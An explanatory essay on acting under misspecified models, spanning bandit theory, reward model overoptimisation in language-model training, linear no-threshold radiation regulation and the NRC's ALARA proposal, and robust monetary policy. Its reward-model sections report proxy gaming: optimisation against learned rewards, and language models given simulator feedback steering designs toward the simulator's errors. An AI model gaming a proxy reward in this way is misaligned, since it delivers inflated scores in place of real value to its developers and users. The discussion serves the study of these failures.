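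Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this knowledge can be nearly useless. In their multi-step problems, the number of trials a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the learner already knows where every action leads. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) applied the argument to single decisions in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* and found the point at which the difficulty disappears.

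We can picture the features of each answer as an arrow of length 1. In three dimensions, only three arrows can be at right angles to one another, but in 10,000 dimensions about 268,000 can be nearly at right angles, so that the overlap between any two (the sum of the products of their features) is at most 0.1 in size. If one of these 268,000 answers is worth 1 and the others nothing, a linear model that uses the good answer's features as its weights is within 0.1 of the truth everywhere, because the weighted sum is 1 for the good answer and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other. But any of the answers could be the good one, and testing a worthless answer gives 0 whichever one is good, so the learner has to test about 134,000 answers on average to find it.

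In this example, e is 0.1 and missing the good answer costs 1, or 10e. For other losses, Lattimore and colleagues show that in the worst case the average number of trials is at least

½ exp((d − 1)/8 × (e/loss)²).

| Loss the learner will accept, with 10,000 features | Trials needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 5e | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10e | 134,000 |
| 20e | 11 |
| 100e, which is e√d | 1 |

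They also prove that a learner who accepts a loss of order e√d avoids this explosion. The learner tests a set of answers whose features cover all directions well, fits a linear model by least squares, and chooses the answer with the highest prediction. For 10,000 features, about 89,000 tests guarantee a loss of at most 285e, however many answers there are. The square root appears because the errors at the tested answers, each at most e, can add up instead of cancelling when the model predicts an untested answer.

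This is consistent with the bound of 2e, which assumes that the decision-maker already has a model within e of the truth. In the example, anyone who had the right weights would pick the good answer, but the learner has to find them. After 1,000 tests that all gave 0, the least-squares fit predicts 0 everywhere, which is wrong by 1 at the good answer. Its average error is still tiny, and Lattimore and colleagues point out that someone who only wants good predictions on average avoids the factor √d. Du and colleagues similarly argue that the learner does not know on which distribution of actions the regression should be accurate.

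It is unclear how often real problems are this bad. Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not unusual, since almost any choice of features leads to a hard case in their construction. But the construction requires a good answer that no other answer resembles. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies smooth curves and surfaces in which an error in one region has little effect on predictions elsewhere. For many of these models, the factor falls from a square root to a logarithm or a power of a logarithm. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) studies models whose errors shrink as actions get closer to the best one. The lasting loss then depends only on the error at the best action, which can be much smaller than e.

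All these results require some limit on the model's error. According to *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), a learner who knows that a linear model is wrong, but not by how much, does effectively no better than a learner with no model.

### What experiments have measured

Measuring the true value of an answer is expensive because people have to judge it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. When they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. They called this fall overoptimisation.

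With d now standing for the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

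If the reward model's errors were normal and independent of true value, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score instead of falling. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in open models, and think it more likely that the errors depend on true value. The features that produce an extreme overestimate may also make an answer worse. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results.

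Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

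σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. If p is 1 in 1,000, then 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.6σ, and raising the KL above 6.4 cannot increase it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.2σ.

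Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R-squared of 0.99 for the smallest model, compared with 0.57 for a straight line in M. Plain ln M fitted that model's scores almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, so it excludes heavy tails.

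Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measured regret exactly for a proxy score that comes from a simulator instead of a learned model. The task is to choose parts for a genetic circuit, a set of genes engineered to compute a logical function in a cell. The simulator used as the proxy takes little compute and predicts the circuit's output. More detailed simulators also predict other effects, such as how much the circuit slows the cell's growth. Flynn scored all 21,362 designs in the study. On a scale where 0 is the best design and 1 the worst, the design that the simpler simulator ranked highest had an average regret of 0.37 over 72 combinations of parts, circuit and goal.

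Flynn then had language models propose designs. When the models saw the approximate simulator's score for each proposal and could revise it, regret rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. Regret rose similarly under a form of evolutionary search with the same feedback. Under best-of-n selection, where the models never saw the score, regret fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed at 0.88 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The contrast suggests that feedback lets a model steer its designs towards the simulator's errors, but regret under best-of-n started so high that it had little room to rise.

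In a more convincing control experiment, Flynn scored the same proposals against two detailed simulators and found that more optimisation did harm only where the simple simulator's score was wrong. On growth, the simple simulator's top-scoring design is poor, and more optimisation raised regret from 0.56 to 0.67. On the separation between the circuit's "on" and "off" signals, that same design is the best, and more optimisation lowered regret from 0.31 to 0.20. However, the detailed scores also come from simulations, and nobody built the circuits to check them.

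### When nobody observes the true value

These experiments have a gold score to compare with, but human comparisons show only what people chose, so the developer has to infer what they value. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why good predictions do not make such an inference correct. His example is a model that infers shoppers' tastes from the drinks they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The model may then attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or treat tastes as more random than they are. It can still predict purchases well in similar data, even if the "utility" it infers differs from the shoppers' actual utility.

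A reward model has the same weakness. Suppose judges cannot check facts and treat a confident answer as if its quality were one point higher. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly has learned to reward quality plus one point for confidence. Collecting more comparisons from these judges or using a more flexible network would not correct the error, and testing on held-out comparisons would not reveal it. Training against this reward would produce confident answers whether or not they were true.

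One commenter on the essay objected that a capable learner would abandon a bad model, switching from a line to a parabola once the data showed a curve. That works when the data contain the outcome of interest, but it does not help with the judges, because their choices fit the wrong reward perfectly. Another commenter blamed data that are plentiful but not varied enough, which is closer to correct. Comparisons made by experts who had checked the facts would reveal the bonus for confidence. Steinhardt proposes a similar goal, that a model should predict well in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred, but he admits it is unclear how to train for those.

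### How well the safeguards work

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had nearly the same effect as early stopping. The gold score at any KL was the same with or without the penalty, which only made training settle sooner. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Either safeguard works only if the developer knows roughly where the true value peaks, which the reward model's own score does not show. The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests stopping at a KL of about ln(pM), but p is unknown for real questions.

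*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also provides a theoretical case for stopping. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective provably causes a catastrophe, although random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. The right amount again depends on things the developer may not know.

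A developer can cap the scores to guard against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a trading system. Profits really are heavy-tailed, so capping the rewards leaves the system with no incentive to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one.

*Pessimistic estimates* replace each predicted reward by a cautious one. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward r(x) of answer x is within w(x) of the prediction g(x). The system chooses the answer p with the highest value of g(x) − w(x). If b is the best answer, then

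r(b) − r(p) ≤ [g(b) + w(b)] − [g(p) − w(p)] ≤ [g(b) + w(b)] − [g(b) − w(b)] = 2w(b).

Regret now depends only on the uncertainty about the best answer. The reward model can be badly wrong about other answers, as long as w is large for them. Aouad and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the ordinary fit to comparisons can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, if the data cover the right answers.

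It is hard to find a w that is large where the model is wrong. Standard errors don't help, as the planner's straight line showed. Developers often train several models and use their disagreement instead, but models of the same form can have the same error. In Flynn's study, disagreement between versions of the low-compute simulator had almost no correlation (0.09) with the real shortfall. In three of four tests, cautious scores gave worse designs than the plain score. Of 608 cautious selections, 61 reduced regret, 137 increased it and 410 left it unchanged.

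Fresh labels did much better. Flynn used about a third of a fixed budget to rescore the less detailed simulator's top designs with the detailed one. This cut average excess regret from 0.305 to 0.016, and beat spending the whole budget on the detailed simulator (0.034). Flynn chose the fraction on the same data, so it may work less well elsewhere. Labels on the answers a search selects are valuable because they fall where the errors matter, as new sales did for the seller who refitted a line at each price.

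Developers can also refit the reward model on such labels and search again. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) shows how to choose new cases that have high predicted rewards and still cover the alternatives. The method needs few refits, because their number grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions. Its main guarantee assumes that the true reward function is in the model class.

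The number of checks has to grow with the number of samples. In the example with one overrated answer in 1,000, suppose a person checks the ten highest-scoring samples and picks the best. With 1,000 samples, the chance that all ten are bad is about one in ten million. With 5,000 samples it is 3%, and with 100,000 it is almost 100%. These figures assume that the person recognises a bad answer on sight, which the judges who rewarded confidence could not do.

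## Radiation limits and the straight line through zero

A developer who doubts a reward model can pay people to check more answers, but regulators who set radiation limits have no comparable check. At the doses most people receive, any cancers that radiation causes are too few to detect among all the others. Regulators therefore use data on people who received high doses to estimate the risk, and assume that it falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls to zero. This is called the *linear no-threshold* model (LNT). "No threshold" means that the model assumes some risk at every dose above zero.

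Radiation regulators extrapolate from large harms down to small ones, the reverse of what the planner with the parabola did. An error in the estimated harm at low doses makes little difference to any one person, but it applies to millions.

A dose in millisieverts (mSv) measures the energy the body absorbs from radiation, weighted by how harmful that kind of radiation is. American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv, so 1 mSv is 100 millirem (mrem). *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) gives the average American's dose from all sources as about 6.2 mSv a year, and the dose from a coast-to-coast flight as 0.035 mSv.

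### Six curves through one point

BEIR VII, a 2006 report by the US National Academies, estimates that if 100 people with the ages and sexes of the US population each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer because of it. About 42 would develop cancer anyway. The estimate comes mainly from survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, some of whom received far more than 100 mSv.

Suppose this figure is right. The table shows six curves that all give an extra risk of 1% at 100 mSv, and how many extra cancers each implies if ten million people receive 1 mSv apiece. D is the dose divided by 100 mSv.

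| Curve | Extra risk | Extra cancers among ten million people at 1 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper than linear at low doses | 1% × √D | 10,000 |
| Linear, no threshold | 1% × D | 1,000 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.5% × D + 0.5% × D² | 505 |
| Pure quadratic | 1% × D² | 10 |
| Threshold at 10 mSv | none up to 10 mSv, then rising | 0 |
| Protective at low doses | negative at first, then rising | fewer than 0 |

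The square root and the even split in the third row are only illustrations, but biological arguments support each type of curve. Radiation crosses tissue in separate tracks, and a single track can damage a cell's DNA. At low doses, doubling the dose doubles the number of cells hit without changing what happens in each, which gives a straight line. If damage requires two tracks through the same cell, the risk rises with the square of the dose, and a mixture of the two kinds of damage gives the linear-quadratic curve. BEIR VII uses that curve for leukaemia. For other cancers it uses a straight line, after dividing the slope found at high doses by 1.5 because a unit of dose seems to do less harm at low doses.

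A threshold would exist if cells repaired all the damage from small doses. Supporters of *hormesis* argue that small doses even prevent cancers by stimulating the body's defences. The risk could also rise more steeply at low doses than a straight line implies, for example if a few people are unusually sensitive.

LNT, which people often describe as the worst case, is the worst case only among curves that never flatten as the dose rises. If we know only that more radiation never does less harm, the extra risk at 1 mSv could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, which would mean up to 100,000 cancers among the ten million.

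### How many people a study would need

Suppose researchers follow an exposed group and an equally large unexposed group for life, and 42% of the unexposed people develop cancer. For an 80% chance of detecting an excess risk s at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.42 × 0.58 / s² = 3.8 / s²

people. Under the linear model, s is 0.01 at 100 mSv and falls in proportion to the dose, so the number of people rises with the square of the reduction.

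| Dose | Excess risk under LNT | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 1% | 38,000 |
| 10 mSv | 0.1% | 3.8 million |
| 1 mSv | 0.01% | 380 million |

At 1 mSv, each group would have to be larger than the population of the United States. At 10 mSv, telling the line apart from the pure quadratic would take about 4.7 million people per group, because the two excess risks differ by only 0.09 percentage points.

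Even a study of that size could give the wrong answer. If smoking raised lifetime cancer risk by 15 percentage points, 7 more smokers per 10,000 people in the exposed group than in the other group would produce the whole excess expected at 1 mSv. More participants would make this false result look more certain. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, concludes that epidemiology alone generally can't show whether a few tens of mSv cause cancer.

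### Bomb survivors and nuclear workers

The study of atomic bomb survivors is still the main evidence. In 2012 Ozasa and colleagues reported on 86,611 survivors, of whom 10,929 had died of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) by the end of 2003. When they fitted a curve with a threshold, the best estimate of the threshold was zero. But the lowest range of doses with a statistically significant increase in these deaths extended up to 200 mSv. The survivors also received their doses all at once, whereas people who work at or live near nuclear plants receive theirs over years.

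INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, covers slow exposure. The researchers matched doses that employers had recorded from workers' badges with causes of death. The 2023 results, by David Richardson and colleagues, cover 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% interval from 27% to 77%. For the gamma rays that most of these workers encountered, a gray equals 1,000 mSv, so 100 mSv raised the rate by about 5%. When the researchers used only doses up to 100 mSv, the slope roughly doubled, although its interval widened. These data don't suggest that LNT exaggerates the risk.

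The main objection is that a small bias could produce the estimated effect, which accounts for only about 1 in 100 of the cancer deaths because most workers' doses were low, around 20 mSv on average. The researchers had no smoking records for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer changed the slope only modestly. Early badges were inaccurate, but the slope was steeper among workers hired later, when measurement had improved. Some workers had also inhaled radioactive material or received neutrons, which the badges recorded poorly or not at all. Below 20 mSv, the interval for the slope includes zero. Pappas describes the worker studies as evidence about doses under 100 mrem (1 mSv), but the low-dose range in INWORKS extends to 100 mSv.

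Studies of other groups differ. A 2023 European study of nearly 950,000 people who had CT scans when young found that 100 mSv to the bone marrow roughly tripled the risk of blood cancers. Critics of such studies suspect that some children had scans because they were already ill, although the researchers reduced this problem by excluding cancers found soon after a scan. In Kerala, in southern India, radioactive sand exposes villagers to several times the usual natural dose. A 2009 study of about 70,000 of them found no increase in cancer. Its estimate was −13% per gray, with a 95% interval from −58% to 46%. That range is compatible with a protective effect, no effect, or a slope almost as steep as the one among the nuclear workers.

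In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, rejected three petitions to abandon LNT. The petitions relied largely on hormesis, and the NRC found no compelling evidence for using it in radiation protection. A 2026 NRC proposal cites a 2020 review, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. The evidence against a high threshold is therefore fairly strong, but below about 10 mSv it can't distinguish the straight line from a shallower or steeper curve.

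### "Safe" doses of chemicals

Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals usually have even less evidence. They use tests on animals given high doses, often in groups of 50, to estimate the dose that would cause cancer in perhaps one person in a million. In 1971 an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showed how much the choice of curve matters by comparing three curves that all predict tumours in half of the animals at a dose of 1. The one-hit curve assumes that a single event can start a tumour. The other two assume that animals differ in how much they can tolerate. The table extends the comparison to the dose that each curve implies for a risk of one in a million.

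| Curve | Tumours at dose ¼ | Tumours at dose 2 | Dose for a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 16% | 75% | 0.0000014 |
| Log-logistic | 16% | 70% | 0.00001 |
| Log-probit | 16% | 69% | 0.0014 |

With 50 animals, the observed share at a dose of 2 typically differs from the true share by 6 or 7 percentage points, so the experiment could hardly distinguish the curves, even though the safe doses they imply differ by a factor of nearly 1,000.

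Estimates from real data have varied even more. In 1978 a National Academy of Sciences committee listed predictions of how many people would get bladder cancer from saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused tumours in rats. The predictions ranged from 0.001 to 5,200 cases per million people, depending on the curve and the method of converting a rat's dose into a human one. Researchers later found that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people, and in 2000 the US government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens.

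Testing more animals helps only a little. In the 1970s a US government laboratory gave a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to find the dose that causes tumours in 1% of them, but a 1% risk is still 10,000 times the one that regulators care about. The shape of the curve also depended on the organ, with liver tumours increasing roughly in a straight line with the dose and bladder tumours staying rare until the dose was high.

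### How a straight line became the default

In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute proposed using the log-probit curve with a deliberately shallow slope. The FDA adopted a version of this method for drug residues in meat, but in 1979 it proposed a straight line instead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already borrowed the linear model from radiation protection in 1976.

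That year Kenny Crump and colleagues gave the line a theoretical basis. They assumed that a chemical adds to a process that already causes some cancers. Suppose the risk is proportional to the square of the total dose, the existing background is equivalent to a dose b, and the chemical adds a dose d. The extra risk is then proportional to

(b + d)² − b² = 2bd + d²,

which is almost a straight line when d is much smaller than b. The same is true of any smooth curve that is already rising at b.

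This argument could greatly change the radiation estimates. Natural radiation gives a person about 200 mSv over a lifetime. If the quadratic applies to the total dose, natural plus added, and 100 mSv on top of the background still causes cancer in 1% of people, then an extra 1 mSv to each of ten million people causes about 800 cancers instead of 10. The argument fails if the body fully repairs the damage from a slow background dose before more arrives, which is roughly what supporters of a threshold believe.

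In the 1980s the EPA's usual formula for the probability of a tumour was

P(d) = 1 − exp(−q₀ − q₁d − q₂d² − …),

where none of the q's can be negative. At very low doses, the extra risk is close to q₁d. The agency used the upper 95% confidence limit for q₁ rather than the best estimate. Even when the best estimate is zero, the upper limit is positive, because a small experiment cannot rule out a small risk. Seeing no tumours in 50 animals, for instance, is compatible with a risk of up to 6%. The EPA's 1986 guidelines warned that the true risk could be as low as zero.

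Since 2005, the EPA's default has been to find a dose that causes tumours in a measurable share of animals, often 10%, take a cautious lower limit for that dose, and draw a straight line from there to zero. Even without the lower limit, the straight line nearly eliminates the disagreement between the three curves in the table. The 10% dose is 0.15, 0.16 or 0.17, depending on the curve, so the one-in-a-million dose is between 0.0000015 and 0.0000017. This agreement comes from the rule and doesn't make the answer more likely to be true. The agency can drop the line when it knows enough about how a chemical causes cancer to justify another curve.

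### Doses as low as reasonably achievable

Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, no limit above zero removes all the risk. Regulators therefore combine dose limits with a rule to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In the United States, the limits are 1 mSv a year for members of the public, on top of background radiation, and 50 mSv a year for workers. Even below those limits, licensees must make reasonable efforts to reduce doses.

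ALARA matters because the limit for workers permits a lot of risk. Richardson, who led the INWORKS analysis, told Pappas that under the linear model, a worker who received 50 mSv every year of a career would face an additional lifetime cancer risk of about 20%. The US workplace safety agency treats one additional death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. Actual doses are normally far below the limit, partly because of ALARA.

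The linear model is also easy to apply. If risk is proportional to dose, 1 rem to one person does as much harm as a tenth of a rem to each of ten people, and regulators can add up doses in "person-rem". With a threshold, they would have to know how much radiation each person had already received from other sources.

Regulators can also use the linear model, with a value for a life, to decide when to stop reducing doses. In 2022 the NRC multiplied a risk of death of 0.058% per rem by $9 million per life, which gives about $5,200 per person-rem. Shielding that spares 20 workers a tenth of a rem each year would then be worth up to $10,400 a year. The same price would minimise maximum regret if the true risk per rem could be anything from zero to twice the linear estimate, a range in which LNT is in the middle rather than at the cautious end.

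In practice, licensees often spend much more. According to the NRC, licensees' own benchmarks are generally far above $5,200, and many licensees have come to assume that they should take any available step to reduce doses. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". This criticism is compatible with LNT, because even someone who accepts the linear model should refuse to pay $50,000 to avoid a harm worth $5,200.

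A more serious charge is that such caution makes nuclear power more expensive and leads countries to burn more fossil fuel, whose smoke also kills. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that replacing nuclear power, mostly with coal, caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year in Germany. This shows how much harm giving up reactors can do, but Germany closed them for political reasons, not because of ALARA. It is much harder to say how much ALARA adds to a reactor's price. The NRC expects its proposed changes to save the industry only $9.53 million a year, while Pappas notes that a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. Advocates of small new reactors argue that the rules also slow design and licensing, which the NRC's estimate may not capture well.

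### Evacuation at Fukushima

The 2011 Fukushima reactor accident shows more directly how caution about radiation can do harm. About 165,000 people left their homes, some on government orders and others by choice. The prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, such as disrupted medical care and the strain of moving. That is about 1.4% of the number who left.

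The linear model can put the two harms on the same scale. BEIR VII estimates that a little over half of radiation-induced cancers would be fatal, so a 1.4% risk of death corresponds to a dose of about 250 mSv. A United Nations scientific committee estimated that evacuation spared adults in the worst-affected towns up to about 50 mSv, which corresponds to a 0.3% risk of fatal cancer. By this rough measure, evacuation did about five times as much harm as the radiation would have done, even to the people who would have received the highest doses.

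The comparison overstates the harm of the evacuation, because the earthquake and tsunami caused some of the indirect deaths. It also overstates the benefit, because most evacuees would have received much less than 50 mSv. Many of those who died were old, so they lost fewer years of life than a typical cancer victim, but they were also the least likely to live long enough to develop a cancer from radiation. Nomura and colleagues found in 2013 that death rates among evacuated nursing-home residents were 2.7 times as high as before the accident. Even under a model with a much steeper slope than LNT, these residents would have been safer staying until the homes could arrange a safe move.

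Officials could not have known all this in the first days, when the reactors might have released far more radiation than they did. That risk was a good reason to move people quickly, but it does not justify keeping them away for years once the doses were known. Officials could have used the linear model to make the right decision about how long to keep people away if they had counted the deaths from evacuation as well as those from radiation.

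### The American proposal to drop ALARA

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order describes LNT as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

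The NRC's proposal, released on 1 July 2026, would keep the linear model and remove ALARA. The NRC accepts that LNT is uncertain at very low doses but writes that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" exists. It also decided against basing limits on a threshold for cancer, because scientists have not established one. The wording is not entirely consistent, since the NRC also plans to use "selected aspects" of the linear model rather than adhere strictly to LNT and its lack of a threshold.

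In place of ALARA, licensees would follow a "graded approach", with stricter protective measures as doses get closer to the limits. According to Pappas, they would not have to reduce public doses already below 0.25 mSv a year, and between 0.25 and 1 mSv they could use a cost-benefit analysis to show that a reduction isn't worthwhile. The proposal's example of a reasonable cost, $5,200 per person-rem according to the American Institute of Physics, depends on the linear model.

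The NRC justifies the change by arguing that ALARA is too subjective. In 2021 it defended the rule by saying that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description correct but now argues that inspectors and licensees have not followed it consistently. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that the NRC considered just clarifying the word "reasonable" but concluded that this would not be enough. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "we're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

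The proposal would keep the standard dose limits but add exceptions. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within another limit, and licensees could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Some supporters of reform wanted to raise the standard limits themselves. A 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory recommended doing so, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

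Critics expect doses to rise. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public doses are now well below 0.25 mSv a year and may not stay there without regulatory pressure. For example, plants now aim to keep the dose from radioactive waste water at or below 0.03 mSv a year, but the proposal would require action only at 0.25 mSv.

The NRC calculates that 1 mSv a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer from 20% to 20.35%. If the added risk is proportional to the dose, 0.25 mSv a year would cause roughly 88 deaths per 100,000 people over their lifetimes, compared with about 11 at 0.03 mSv a year. Very few people receive the full dose that a plant is allowed to cause, so the actual increase in deaths would probably be much smaller.

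At $5,200 per person-rem, the industry's expected savings of $9.53 million a year are equivalent to about 1,800 person-rem, or roughly one cancer death a year under the linear model. The harm would outweigh the savings if the change raised the annual dose of more than about 83,000 people from 0.03 to 0.25 mSv. The change would be worthwhile if most of the savings came from paperwork and doses hardly changed. The NRC expects existing plants to change little, but it has no way to guarantee this once the obligation to reduce doses is gone.

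Other objections concern the replacement rule. In comments filed on 31 August, a group of state attorneys general called the graded approach "nebulous", according to the California Attorney General (2026). If they are right, the proposal replaces one ambiguity with another. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written on behalf of former EPA staff, calls the changes "deeply flawed" and asks the NRC to redo or abandon them. Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, wants any change to rest on the best available science and preserve public trust.

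The NRC has not yet issued a final rule, so its July proposal remains its latest position on LNT. The executive order called for final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, lists 17 February 2027 as the expected date for this rule.

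## Setting interest rates with a model the central bank distrusts

A central bank has to set its interest rate every few weeks, using models of the economy that its own staff don't fully trust. Higher rates reduce spending and inflation, but economists disagree about how much and how soon. The oldest advice is to change rates less than the model implies. Later work, which gave more weight to the possibility that the model is wrong, often found that the bank should make larger changes than the model implies.

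### Doing less when the effect is uncertain

Suppose inflation is g points above target, and raising the interest rate by r lowers inflation by kr. The bank does not know k, but it knows that k has mean b and variance v. If the harm is the square of the remaining gap, the expected loss is

(g − br)² + vr²,

plus a constant for other shocks. The first term is the square of the average miss. The second arises because a larger move makes the outcome less predictable. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied this problem, and Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, derives the solution:

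r = bg / (b² + v).

With b = 1 and v = 0.25, the bank should raise the rate by 0.8g, which closes 80% of the gap on average. The expected loss is then 0.20g², compared with 0.25g² if the bank tries to close the whole gap and g² if it does nothing. Uncertainty about the other shocks is no reason for caution, because it adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the bank does.

The formula assumes that the model has the right form, with the effect of a rate change proportional to its size and only the coefficient uncertain. If a cut from 1% to zero has a much smaller effect than a cut from 5% to 4%, no choice of b and v describes the economy correctly. The bank also has to know the mean and variance of k, which is a demanding requirement when it doubts the model.

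### An adversary who pays to change the model

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, borrow a method from control engineers, who had found that policies designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than expected. The bank keeps its model, a probability distribution q over outcomes, but imagines an adversary who sees its policy and may replace q with any other distribution p. The adversary pays a price θ for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence R(p, q). The bank chooses the policy with the lowest value of

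max over p of { E_p[loss] − θR(p, q) }.

This is called robust control. Lanzani's cautious agent used the same criterion, with 1/λ as the penalty weight. When the bank's penalty weight, θ, is infinite, the adversary leaves the model unchanged and the bank minimises expected loss under it.

The adversary's best choice has a simple form. Let Z be the average of e^(loss/θ) under q, and define

p*(outcome) = q(outcome) × e^(loss/θ) / Z.

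Writing out the divergences shows that, for every p,

E_p[loss] − θR(p, q) = θ ln Z − θR(p, p*).

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary chooses p* and the criterion equals θ ln Z. Statisticians call the change from q to p* *exponential tilting* because it multiplies the probability of each outcome by an exponential function of that outcome's loss.

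Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise causes no loss, so the expected loss is 1. If θ is 20, the 1% is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, which gives 1.48 before rescaling. The sum used for rescaling, Z, is 0.99 + 1.48 = 2.47, so the worst-case probability of the loss is 1.48/2.47, or 60%. The criterion is 20 × ln 2.47, or about 18.

| Price θ | Worst-case probability of the loss | Criterion |
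|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 60% | 18 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 54 |

A bank that could avoid the gamble by accepting a certain loss of 10 would do so at a price of 20 but not at 50.

Because the adversary could have chosen the true distribution as p, the expected loss under that distribution is at most the criterion plus θ times its divergence from the model. At θ = 20, the criterion is 18, so if the divergence is 0.5, the expected loss is at most 18 + 10 = 28. A lower θ raises the criterion but makes the bound grow more slowly as the divergence increases.

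### When the criterion is infinite

The criterion is finite only if the average of e^(loss/θ) is finite, so large losses must be rare enough to offset the exponential. Suppose the bank's target misses are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, and the loss is the square of the miss. The expected loss is then 1, while the criterion is 1.4 at θ = 4, 3.2 at θ = 2.1, and infinite at θ = 2 or below. If the criterion is infinite for every available policy, the bank cannot use it to rank them.

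With heavier tails, no finite penalty θ on divergence is high enough to limit the expected loss the adversary can cause. If the probability of a loss above t is 1/t³ for t of 1 or more, the expected loss is only 1.5, but e^(t/θ) eventually outgrows t³ for any θ. The adversary can then raise the expected loss without limit, with almost no divergence, by moving a little probability to enormous losses, as in Kwa and colleagues' proof.

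Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, avoid the problem by assuming that losses have an upper limit, and note that in practice one can always impose a cap. But the answer may then depend mostly on the cap. In the last example with θ = 20, a cap of 1,000 gives a criterion of at least 585 and a cap of 10,000 gives at least 9,447, although the expected loss is about 1.5 in both cases.

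### Why robust policy often reacts more strongly

The first studies of robust monetary policy seemed to contradict Brainard. Barlevy lists five, from 1999 to 2002, in which a bank that feared errors in its model should respond more strongly to news than one that trusted it.

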